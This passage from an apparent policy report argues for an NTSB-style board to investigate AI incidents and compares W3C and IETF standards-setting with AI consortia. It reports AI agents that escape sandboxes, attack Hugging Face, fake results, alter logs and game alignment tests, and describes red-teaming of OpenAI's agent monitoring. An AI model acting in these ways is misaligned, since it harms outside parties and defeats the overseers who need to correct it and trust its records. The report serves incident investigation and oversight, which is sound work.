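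Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, and both sides could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about what its staff may share, and an employee can break one while sincerely trying to help an investigation. Wijk and colleagues credited "forthcoming and collaborative researchers" at OpenAI with much of what they learned. Whoever is right, the next researcher METR wants to interview will know that a colleague says he lost his job over how he talked to METR, and will probably check with a lawyer first.

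A company and its investigators could reduce this problem by signing an agreement beforehand that specifies what employees may disclose, who decides in doubtful cases, and that nobody will face discipline for answering in good faith. Without a statute, though, the company would have to enforce that promise against itself.

Outside scrutiny at OpenAI continued after the dismissals. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise covered a kind of safeguard that OpenAI had put off limits in August, so the company was evidently willing to accept bad news about such safeguards, at least when outsiders were testing whether a system could fail rather than investigating whether it had.

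### Too few investigators

The same organisations keep appearing in these investigations. METR has examined both OpenAI and Anthropic, and for the Hugging Face work it needed to borrow a third investigator from Redwood Research, which later helped test OpenAI's monitoring. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which is looking into both companies. Advising the regulator while needing the companies' goodwill puts METR in a delicate position, though nothing suggests that it has mishandled any of these roles. If METR made a serious mistake, few people outside the companies would be qualified to notice.

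Demand for outside investigators is about to grow. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria are expertise in testing frontier models, no equity in the company, and no financial or operational dependence on it. These are sensible, but the people with the most expertise often work for a frontier developer or used to, and an evaluator that needs a developer's models to do its research is arguably already dependent on that developer.

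Evaluators must also be able to keep secrets. METR disclosed on 31 August that it had two security incidents earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But evaluators will become more attractive targets as they gain employee-like access to several rival companies, and a small non-profit will have to defend information that those companies spend heavily to protect.

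METR's new funding will help it hire, but investigators will need time to gain experience in a field this young. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. The three people who went into OpenAI in July had to work out how to interpret their evidence after they arrived, whereas aviation investigators can learn from half a century of closed cases.

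## What would an accident board for AI need?

People have been proposing an accident board for AI for about ten years. In 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. He wanted independent experts to review plans for important algorithms, monitor the algorithms in use and investigate failures. That is a lot of work for one body, and a board that had found nothing wrong with an algorithm's plans would be badly placed to investigate if the algorithm later failed.

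In 2024 CSET proposed an independent board with a job closer to the NTSB's. It would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations, which developers could use to improve their designs and policymakers to write better rules. CSET also suggested exploring ways to collect technical data about incidents automatically, which might give AI a rough equivalent of the flight recorder.

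*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency much more power, but only over extreme dangers such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose such a danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their procedures.

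Ortega's definition is useful because it covers near misses without listing them. If a developer had claimed that its sandbox would keep agents off the internet, the first escape would be an incident, even if the agent did nothing online. But the proposal covers only publicly available models, so it would not have applied to the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It also makes one agency both investigator and regulator, roles that the United States rightly separates in aviation.

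By September 2026, advocates of an accident board could cite a real attack. In a Guardian article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, Arnold and Llerena wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. They model this body on the NTSB, so it would presumably recommend changes and leave others to order them.

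### What takes the place of wreckage?

The power to compel evidence is useful only if investigators know what to ask for. After an AI incident, they need transcripts of the agents' actions, the prompts and software the agents were working with, a copy of each model, and its training data. Unlike crash investigators, they can also put the same model back into a similar situation and watch what it does.

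Investigators cannot simply read a model's motive from its internal workings. Ortega noted in 2025 that tools for inspecting those workings could not reliably explain why a model had produced a particular output. A model's actions are ambiguous too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, warns that a harmful act is not enough to show that a model is working against its developer's intentions. Researchers who have investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Another post there, *Why did my model do that*, adds that a scheming model, which knowingly and secretly works against its developer, needs a very different fix from a confused one.

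METR published a framework for telling such explanations apart on 28 July 2026, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its origin in training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. METR proposes three main ways to test explanations.

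Investigators would first run the models again in similar situations. In the Hugging Face case, they could give the prototype both possible and impossible hacking tasks. One reader of the report by Wijk and colleagues pointed out that the instructions told agents they would fail if they reached the answer by an unintended route, so investigators could also run each kind of task with and without that warning. Comparing the four combinations would show whether impossible tasks, the warning, or both together made agents look for ways to cheat. If nothing else differed between the runs, this would be good evidence of what triggered the behaviour. It would not explain why this model reacts to an impossible task by attacking another company when a different model might give up.

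Reruns can also miss dangerous behaviour, because a model does not behave the same way every time. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, investigators who run it 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A rerun with a single agent would also leave out any effect the agents had on one another in July, when about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages. And a model that recognises it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so good behaviour in a rerun does not rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

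METR also wants investigators to search the training data. Agents learn partly by attempting tasks and receiving a score, which makes high-scoring conduct more likely in future. Another AI model could read the records of those attempts and flag any that resemble the incident. If it found thousands in which agents had set up secret message boards and scored well, investigators would have strong reason to suspect that this training caused the incident, but not proof, since the model might have picked up the habit elsewhere. Finding no matches would be even harder to interpret, because a model can generalise from conduct that looks quite different. The search could also return too many results, as happened when the initial scan in Anthropic's search for incidents flagged millions of transcripts.

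Retraining a model without the suspect data, which researchers call an ablation, comes closest to a proper experiment on the cause. One OpenAI researcher said the company trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. To test whether this training mattered, OpenAI could train one copy of the model without those exercises and another without a similar amount of unrelated data, then give both copies and the original the same tasks. If the copy trained without the exercises was the only one that didn't join in attacks, the exercises probably contributed. If it still joined in, the exercises weren't necessary for the behaviour, though they might have made it more common.

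Retraining a model is expensive, so investigators would usually have to settle for repeating only the last stage of training or using a smaller model, and a result from a smaller model may not hold for a larger one. Two training runs can also produce different models by chance, so a single comparison proves little. It therefore makes sense to leave retraining until last, after a search has identified a suspected cause and reruns have shown how often the behaviour occurs.

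### Powers and procedures

Arnold and Llerena say that investigations should open only on clear triggers. The trigger should probably be what an agent did, because the damage it causes depends so much on luck. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July attack. A board that relied on such reports might never have opened a case. A better rule would require an investigation whenever an agent breaks into somebody else's systems or causes a death or serious injury. The board could then choose among lesser events, as the NTSB does with highway crashes. Under this rule, the board would have had to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but could have decided whether to investigate the agents' attempts to reach the internet in May.

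The board needs authority over models that a developer is still training or testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The article also warns that a model in internal use might start running outside the company's control or try to corrupt its successor. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees throughout development. It is taking steps to become one of those evaluators, so it has an interest in this proposal, but it is right that examining only released models would often be too late.

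Evidence can disappear quickly. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, tentatively suggests spending the first six hours preserving it, before anyone decides what it means. That order makes sense. A law could require the developer to keep copies of the models, prompts, logs and software environment as soon as a trigger event occurs, and make it a crime to destroy them, as it is for aircraft wreckage. Developers would also have to keep ordinary logs for a minimum period, because nobody can know in advance which records will matter.

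Those logs are of limited use if agents can edit them. In a 6 October post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that developers should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At a minimum, developers should store a copy of the logs where the agents have no write access.

Investigators would also need to be able to run the preserved models. Leaving the models on the developer's premises is probably safest, with investigators working there on isolated machines and the developer required to supply the computing power. Moving a model to a government building would create another place to steal it from. The isolation would have to be better than in the original test, or the investigation could cause another incident. Ortega would allow investigators to query the model extensively and have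 some access to its internal workings, mainly to speed up the inquiry.

The board would need the power to compel testimony, and the law should forbid employers to punish staff for giving it. The board would also have to decide how much of each interview to publish. The NTSB puts transcripts in its public docket, while England's health investigators keep what staff tell them confidential. An AI board could lean towards the English approach with less loss of transparency than in a hospital investigation, because much of the evidence consists of machine records. If it published enough of those records, readers could check its main conclusions without knowing which engineer had said what.

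The law would also have to specify who decides what is confidential. In the 2026 investigations, the companies decided, within limits they had agreed with METR. A board could instead hear the company's objections and decide for itself, and the company could challenge the decision in court before publication. The board might leave out a training method or a working attack, mark each omission, and still describe what the agents did. METR's president told senators in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators cannot get those facts from a report that only the company and its investigators can read in full.

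Finally, somebody has to act on the board's recommendations. Federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond to the NTSB, but an AI board would mostly send its recommendations to private companies. Congress would have to require them to reply by a deadline and publicly explain any refusal. The NTSB can also rely on the FAA to turn its advice into binding rules, though the FAA is sometimes reluctant. No US agency has that job for frontier models. Ortega would let the investigating agency order the changes itself. A separate regulator would be better but harder to get through Congress.

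Checking that a company has fixed the problem may be as hard as finding the cause. Cotra notes that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to game them. A board should therefore test the model on versions of the original incident that the developer has not seen, rather than accept a better score on a familiar test as proof of a fix.

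### Which limits could the law have removed?

Most of the restrictions on the outside investigation at OpenAI came from the investigation's terms. A statute could have replaced those terms, but some difficulties would have remained.

| Limit on the investigators | Power that would remove it | Difficulty that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agreed questions and a fixed period | Authority to set the scope of the inquiry | Judging how far back to look |
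| OpenAI chose and supplied the transcripts | Subpoenas and direct searches of the company's systems | Agents may have altered the records |
| No access to the prototype | A right to run preserved models | The behaviour may not recur |
| Safeguards and planned remedies off limits | Authority to examine the developer's conduct | Staff may still be guarded |
| Six days on the premises | A right to stay as long as the case requires | Too much text for people to read |
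| OpenAI's right to redact and its limit on quotations | Control over publication | Some details could help an attacker |
| Dependence on OpenAI for future access | A legal right of entry and public funding | Many experts have ties to the industry |

An accident board could have more text than its staff can read. A transcript of one million tokens contains about 750,000 words, which takes a person around 50 hours to read. If the 1,300 or so transcripts from OpenAI averaged that length, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them. A board would therefore have to use AI to do most of the reading, as Wijk and colleagues did. Their report left unclear whether they could have used another company's model instead of OpenAI's, and readers asked about this. A board could insist on using several unrelated models and look closely wherever they disagreed. That would help, but the models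 might all make the same mistake.

A duty to preserve records only helps if it is already in force when the incident begins, because no legal power can recover a record that an agent deleted before anyone copied it. A reliable way to tell a scheming model from a confused one has to come from research rather than legislation, though Congress can fund that research and give researchers real cases to study.

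### Objections to the comparison with aviation

An AI accident board may need to limit what it investigates, because AI failures could be too numerous and too varied for it to handle. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of sandboxes and others by faking results, The Decoder reported. Those incidents came from only four companies and predated the summer's attacks. The NTSB handles far more accidents than that by writing only a short brief on most of them. An AI board could do the same if it limited itself to frontier agents and left biased hiring tools, for example, to the agencies that already enforce employment law. It would still have to ignore many events, including some that would turn out to have mattered.

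The variety is harder to deal with. An airliner may stay in service for decades alongside hundreds of almost identical aircraft, so a finding about one helps protect the others. AI developers replace their models every few months. An AI board that took as long as the NTSB usually takes to investigate a major accident would often publish conclusions about a model no longer in use. It would need to issue early findings and focus on practices that outlast a single model, such as how developers build sandboxes, score agents and respond to alerts. The Hugging Face case offered many such lessons.

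An AI board should publish a list of contributing factors, with the evidence for each and how confident the board is in it, instead of naming a probable cause as the NTSB does. Critics can fairly say that nobody can isolate the cause of what a neural network does, since even an ablation shows only that some data contributed. Accident investigators rarely find just one cause either, and the Washington collision report listed a series of them. Some factors will be easy to establish without a theory of neural networks, such as OpenAI's staff letting a test continue after an alert.

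Leaks are a real risk because investigators would learn how to attack several companies' systems and how those companies train their models. Legal protection for confidential information makes a leak punishable, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing it. Keeping the evidence on each developer's premises would at least prevent anyone from stealing everything at once. The greater danger to the board's usefulness may be that it becomes so cautious about leaks that other developers learn nothing from its reports.

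Investigations have overlapped even without an accident board. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal sent OpenAI separate letters with deadlines a week apart, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), and California's Attorney General, the FTC and the European Commission had their own inquiries. Arnold and Llerena would limit investigations to one agency and give it priority. Congress could arrange that among federal agencies, but it has no authority over the European Commission, and states would resist losing their own cases. A board could still reduce the duplication by publishing a factual record that all the other investigators could use.

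Companies that expect a subpoena may also stop writing things down. They would probably still log an agent's actions, because developers need the logs to find faults and the law could require companies to keep them. Discussions among staff are more likely to go unrecorded. A manager who worries about a future inquiry can discuss an alert by phone and leave no record of why the test continued. The law could require a short written reason for any decision to continue after a serious alert, and keep the board's conclusions out of damages suits. Neither rule would make people candid, but together they would give staff less reason to stay silent than they have now, when a frank note mainly helps whoever sues the company.

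The shortage of experts is probably the best objection to creating a large agency at once. Arnold and Llerena would let the board work with groups such as METR, whose new funding is partly for incident investigations. But the board would then depend, as METR does, on the companies' goodwill. It could exclude anyone who had recently worked with the company under investigation, but with so few qualified people, it might soon run out of investigators. A small permanent staff who took a few cases a year would gain experience without depending on any developer for their next case. Congress could then expand the board as more people learned the work.

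### A smaller version in Utah

A state could try some of this without waiting for Congress. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme that can exempt AI companies from certain rules while officials watch how their products perform. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, wrote for the office. Under it, if a generative AI system caused direct harm, officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate the root causes without seeking to punish anyone. Companies in the programme would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

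The framework is only a proposal, but it suggests a way to get cooperation without a subpoena. Companies want the exemption, and Utah could make it depend on keeping the pledge. The arrangement would not cover companies that don't need an exemption, or a frontier developer testing an unreleased model in another state. Because it starts from direct harm, it would also leave out most near misses. Sipics thinks a consistent federal approach is "a ways off".

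## How do web standards bodies set rules without legal power?

An accident board can recommend that developers build better sandboxes, but somebody still has to specify what that means. Two bodies write most of the internet's technical specifications, though neither can force anyone to follow them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers much of what browsers and websites exchange, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) covers the layers underneath, including the protocols computers use to address, carry and encrypt data. Companies that compete hard with one another still follow most of what the two bodies publish.

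### Members, fees and appeals at W3C

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, founded W3C in 1994. According to W3C's *Who we are*, it has 335 member organisations and about 50 staff, and most of its income comes from membership fees. Under W3C's July 2024 rates, an American company with revenue of at least $1 billion pays $77,000 a year, while an American non-profit pays $7,900. Each member has one vote, regardless of its size or fee.

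Working groups write the specifications. Member organisations send employees to these groups, and outside experts can join by invitation. Each group tries to reach consensus, which W3C's *Process Document* (2023) defines as substantial support with no sustained objection. If the group can't reach consensus, the chair can record a decision despite the dissent or, as a last resort, hold a vote with one ballot per organisation.

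Anyone, member or not, can challenge a decision by filing a Formal Objection. W3C's staff then look for a compromise. If they don't find one within 90 days, they must start forming a Council, which consists of the chief executive and two boards that the members mostly elect. Berners-Lee used to decide objections himself, as W3C's Director. W3C (2023) says it did not hand that job to the staff partly because they might be "biased towards maintaining sources of funding over doing the right thing". Members can appeal a Council's ruling, and the whole membership votes on it if 5% of members, about 17 organisations, support the appeal within a week.

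Objections at W3C seldom succeed. Of the ten cases it lists under the formal Council rules, the Council overruled the objections in five and upheld them in one. W3C settled three others by adopting the staff's recommendation without a full hearing and left the last to the chief executive.

In June 2026 a W3C Council considered a draft for presenting digital identity documents through a browser. The draft relied on a mobile driving licence standard that people must pay to read. The Council agreed that the paywall was a real problem but unanimously let the reference stand, because governments were already issuing licences in that format and leaving it out might have pushed developers towards less secure workarounds (W3C, 2026).

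### One specification, from draft to Recommendation

A person or organisation can control a Decentralized Identifier (DID) without a central registry. The DID specification took almost three years to become a Recommendation, W3C's name for a finished standard.

W3C's *DID Working Group* dates the first public draft to November 2019. The next stage, Candidate Recommendation, came in March 2021. To reach that stage, a group must show "wide review", which means that everyone with a stake in the specification, including the general public, has had fair notice and a real chance to comment. W3C does not define the test precisely. Its staff look at whom the group asked, who replied and how the group responded. Many detailed comments from one part of the industry may not be enough.

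The group then had to show that the specification worked in practice, with two independent implementations of each feature, according to *Formal Objections on the DID Spec*, session notes from the Internet Identity Workshop, a conference for people who build such systems. This test catches text that only its writers can understand. If two teams' versions of a feature work differently, the text is probably ambiguous.

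A company could help write a standard and then charge everyone who uses it for the patents it requires. To prevent this, W3C (2020) will not approve a Recommendation if it knows that an essential patent, meaning one that nobody can avoid when following the specification, is not available royalty-free. Working group members have a set period to exclude particular patents. If they exclude none, they must license all their essential patents free of charge. For DIDs, that period was tied to a revised Candidate Recommendation of June 2021, according to W3C's *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (2024). This licensing commitment does not bind companies that stayed out of the group.

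In August 2021 the specification went to the membership for review. Forty members supported it. The three objectors were Google, Apple and Mozilla, which make the three main browser engines, the software that turns code into a working page. Each DID names a "method", a set of rules for creating the identifier and looking it up. Developers had registered about 112 methods, but W3C had not standardised any of them. In an exchange published in *Report for the DiD Formal Objections* (Le Hegaret, 2022), Google's Chris Wilson argued that nobody could write compatible products from the specification alone. Only two methods seemed to work across different companies' software, and they did not use every feature. If he was right, the group had passed tests of the specification's individual parts without showing that they worked together.

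Manu Sporny, whose company Digital Bazaar supported DIDs, complained that the three browser makers had said nothing to the group until days before the vote closed, and that their employees could sit on the Council that would advise on their own objections. Jones (2021), a Microsoft engineer, replied that objections from outside a working group are a useful check. He added that the group should try to win over the browser makers, because their support would make adoption much faster.

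The Director overruled the objections on 30 June 2022, and W3C (2022) announced the Recommendation on 19 July. The ruling did not require Google, Apple or Mozilla to implement the standard.

W3C has since tried to have such disputes raised earlier. Since August 2025, members have reviewed a specification while it is still a Candidate Recommendation, a change W3C made mainly to save a step (W3C, 2025). *Process 2025* (Daoust, 2025) describes a new comment period for a group's charter before members formally review it, so that objections come up before the group has spent years on the work. Council members can also vote to dismiss a colleague whose presence would compromise a decision. In the driving licence case, an editor of the disputed specification gave up his seat.

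### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. People take part as individuals, though employers pay for many of them to do so. The Internet Society, a non-profit, covers much of the IETF's costs, and meeting fees and sponsors also contribute. A committee of randomly selected volunteers chooses a steering group, which appoints the working group chairs and approves the specifications.

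The IETF has no list of members, so it cannot hold a proper vote, and it doesn't want to. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, quotes its motto, "rough consensus and running code". At meetings, a chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to get a sense of opinion in the room. Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with an option, rather than who likes it, and then to find out why. The group has to answer each technical objection, even if the objector remains unsatisfied.

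A hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with, while five in favour may be enough if the hundred against them are only repeating a point the group has already answered. This makes it harder for a company to win by sending more employees, but it also depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick admitted that the IETF's practice had drifted towards majority rule. An unhappy participant can appeal to the group's area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction.

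The IETF is less strict than W3C about evidence and patents, at least at first. A specification can usually become a Proposed Standard, the first official level, before anyone has implemented it. A full Internet Standard needs widely used independent implementations that work together, but many successful specifications never move beyond the first level. Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of but do not have to license them for free.

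### Why companies follow standards nobody enforces

If a browser cannot read a format that most websites use, its users see broken pages and switch to another browser. Website owners likewise lose visitors if they use formats that some browsers cannot read. Once enough companies adopt a standard, the others lose more by ignoring it than by following it, and free patent licences remove one reason to refuse. Users notice when a browser fails, so nobody has to inspect it.

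The motive to follow a standard is much weaker when the benefit goes to somebody else. In 2000 the IETF advised network operators to block outgoing traffic with a forged sender address, which attackers use to overwhelm other people's systems. An operator that follows this advice pays for filtering that mostly protects other networks. Many operators adopted it, but others still let forged traffic out more than two decades later.

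Even when companies have a strong motive to follow a standard, those whose products must implement it have the most power. In 2004 W3C was developing a replacement for HTML, the language of web pages, that would have been incompatible with much of the existing web. Mozilla and Opera wanted to extend HTML instead, but a W3C workshop rejected the idea. People from those two companies and Apple then set up the WHATWG to do it. W3C adopted the group's draft as the basis for its own work in 2007, and for years the two bodies published competing versions. In 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla now run the WHATWG's steering group, and a new HTML feature generally needs the support of at least two browser engines.

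Encrypted Media Extensions, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) specification, lets browsers play films through software that prevents copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that American law could expose people to lawsuits for examining that software, even if they were looking for security flaws. It wanted W3C members to promise not to sue such researchers. Members could not agree, and in July 2017 W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the specification without the promise. The EFF forced the first appeal vote in W3C's history, lost by 108 to 57 with 20 abstentions, and resigned from W3C that September.

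The main browsers had already built in the extensions, and Netflix was using them. A different result would have denied the specification W3C's endorsement but probably would not have removed it from any browser. The EFF was also asking for a rule about how companies treat people rather than how their products exchange data, and W3C rarely attempts such rules.

W3C's endorsement does not ensure that browsers keep supporting a feature. The current edition of its specification for making phones vibrate became a Recommendation in 2016. By 2024 Firefox no longer supported it in practice, and Caceres (2024), writing from Apple, noted that no other browser maker had shown interest in years. W3C's staff wanted to mark it obsolete, but the Council upheld an objection, the only one on its list to succeed, so the specification is still a Recommendation. Le Hégaret (2025) reported in *Vibration API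 (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* that the Council expected some members to object to further work without a plan to ship the feature in several major browser engines.

### Do Not Track

Under Do Not Track, a browser would add a short message to each request it sent, telling the website that the user did not want to be tracked. The message did not block anything, so the website and the advertising companies on its pages would still receive the same information and would have to choose not to use it. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019) set out what honouring the message involved, but only for sites that chose to claim they were doing so.

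W3C's working group began in 2011 and soon faced a dispute over who should decide to send the Do Not Track message. Microsoft proposed that Internet Explorer 10 send it by default, even for users who had expressed no preference. Yahoo and other sites said they would ignore requests from that browser, Computerworld reported. Their objection was reasonable, since a default setting is little evidence of what a user wants. But they also had money at stake, because a popular browser's default could have cut off data on a large part of their audience. Microsoft had less to lose because it earned most of its income from other sources.

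In 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, proposed a compromise. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that companies would keep less information about the exact pages a person had visited but could still collect and use presumed interests, such as travel. The standards group rejected the proposal in July, after nearly two years, eight in-person meetings and thousands of emails. It thought people who had asked not to be tracked would be confused if targeting and collection continued as before.

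The alliance left the group on 17 September. Mastria (2013), its managing director, wrote that it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution. The alliance also accused Peter Swire, a former co-chair, of rejecting its efforts out of hand. In a reply that Jaffe (2013) passed on, Swire called his own actions "the most convenient excuse" for leaving, though he shared the frustration at the lack of progress. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, blamed the advertisers for opposing a system that gave users control (CDD's *Digital Ad Lobby withdraws from Do-Not Track at WC3*). A more accommodating chair might have kept the alliance in the group longer, but could not have given its members a commercial reason to collect less data.

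The group continued without the alliance, and the specification became a Candidate Recommendation in August 2015. By 2018 every major browser could send the message, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), and the group hoped that websites might use it to manage consent under European privacy law. Few websites adopted the specification, and W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

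Browser makers added the Do Not Track setting because it took little work and some users wanted it. Websites would have lost revenue by honoring it. Users can see when a site ignores a shared format because the site looks broken, but they had no easy way to tell whether a site was ignoring Do Not Track, since that didn't change how the site looked.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, works in almost the same way, but California law requires many businesses to treat it as a request not to sell the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case brought by the state's Attorney General, partly over its failure to honour the signal.

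### What a standards body can and cannot do

The main strength of W3C and the IETF is that the people who write the specifications often build the products too. They know which requirements are practical, and engineers are more likely to accept a specification if their objections to it received a proper answer.

Web standards also cross borders more easily than laws do. A browser maker usually ships much the same code everywhere, so one specification can change products in countries whose governments had no part in writing it. Some standards later gain legal force. In 2024 the US Justice Department wrote W3C's accessibility guidelines into a rule for state and local governments' websites.

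W3C does most of its checking before it publishes a Recommendation. Afterwards, it has no right to enter a company's offices, search its systems or demand its records. Its chief executive can suspend people from groups for serious misconduct, but W3C has no penalty for a company that ignores a Recommendation or falsely claims to follow it.

W3C also doesn't have to investigate when something goes wrong. Working groups must keep a public record of errors that people report in a Recommendation, which helps when the error is in the text. If a company implements the text badly, or ignores it and harms somebody, it is up to the company or the authorities to find out why. When Do Not Track failed, nobody at W3C had to find out which websites had received the Do Not Track signal and tracked the user anyway.

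## Can an industry consortium set safety standards for AI?

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. OpenAI adopted it four months later, and by the end of 2025 developers had built thousands of compatible tools. The same companies have no agreed rule on how strong a sandbox must be before anyone uses it to test AI agents that can hack. Their engineers could write one, but the companies have less reason to agree on it than they had to adopt MCP, which gives them connections their customers want. A company that skips an expensive safety test may release its product first.

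### What the existing bodies produce

AI developers take part in many standards groups. Some are new consortia, and others are long-established bodies such as ISO and the IEC, which publish international standards, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC.

| Body | What it produces | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety guidance, research grants and a private channel for warnings | Members, but only in how they use what others share |
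| MLCommons | Tests that compare the speed and safety of AI systems | Companies that want to publish official scores |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Free guidance on protecting AI systems from attack | Nobody |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Shared formats and software for agents | Nobody, but products that ignore the formats may not work with others |
| W3C and IETF | Specifications for AI features in browsers and on networks | Nobody, with similar practical pressure |
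| ISO/IEC | Standards for managing AI and its risks | Companies that seek certification or promise it in a contract |
| CEN-CENELEC | European standards that support the AI Act | Nobody, but following one can help to show compliance with the law |

MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block set up under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were among the first members, according to Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards*. The protocol's technical format has spread quickly, but using it doesn't ensure that developers follow its safety advice. According to the specification, developers should get a user's consent before an agent uses a tool, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this.

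Most of the AI work at W3C and the IETF is also about helping systems work together. W3C is developing a way for browsers to run AI models on a user's device. An IETF group is defining a signal that website owners can use to tell AI companies whether they may train on a site's content. Companies will be free to ignore the signal, as most websites ignored Do Not Track.

MLCommons comes closer to limiting risk. Its AILuminate test, released in December 2024, scores chatbots on how often they give unsafe answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime. Buyers can use the scores to compare products, but the test sets no minimum score and does not cover whether an agent stays in its sandbox. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others launched the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024. It publishes advice on securing AI systems and responding to incidents, but nobody checks whether its members follow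 the advice.

A newer body, the Appia Foundation, may eventually help with checking. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes it as a project to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can apply. Those assessors will need substantive standards, but at present most limits on dangerous models come from each developer's own safety framework, which the developer can rewrite at any time. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards, explains that the international standards go through a consensus process and need a recognised body's approval.

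### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum is the consortium best placed to deal with AI incidents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its director told Congress that it had put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations, and that it has a policy against lobbying (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum's *Membership* requires members to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so most companies that an escaped agent might attack could not join.

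In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records. It covers three categories, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* sets out:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, including "jailbreaks", which get a model to ignore its safeguards.
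- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. This protects the sender's trade secrets and makes it harder for rivals to use the channel for commercial deals.

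By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update*. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The forum says that member companies made concrete improvements as a result, but it has not published a figure or an example that an outsider could check. Although it cannot publish working jailbreaks, it could publish how many warnings members had sent and how quickly the others had acted on them.

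No public evidence shows that the channel played any part in the 2026 incidents. On 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's admission, the newest item under "Latest News" on the Frontier Model Forum's website was still the February update. The May escapes would have fitted the third category, which includes autonomy and hacking, but nobody had a duty to share them. A private warning in May might have prompted Anthropic to search its own test records two months earlier than it did. The warning would not have reached Hugging Face, which is not a member.

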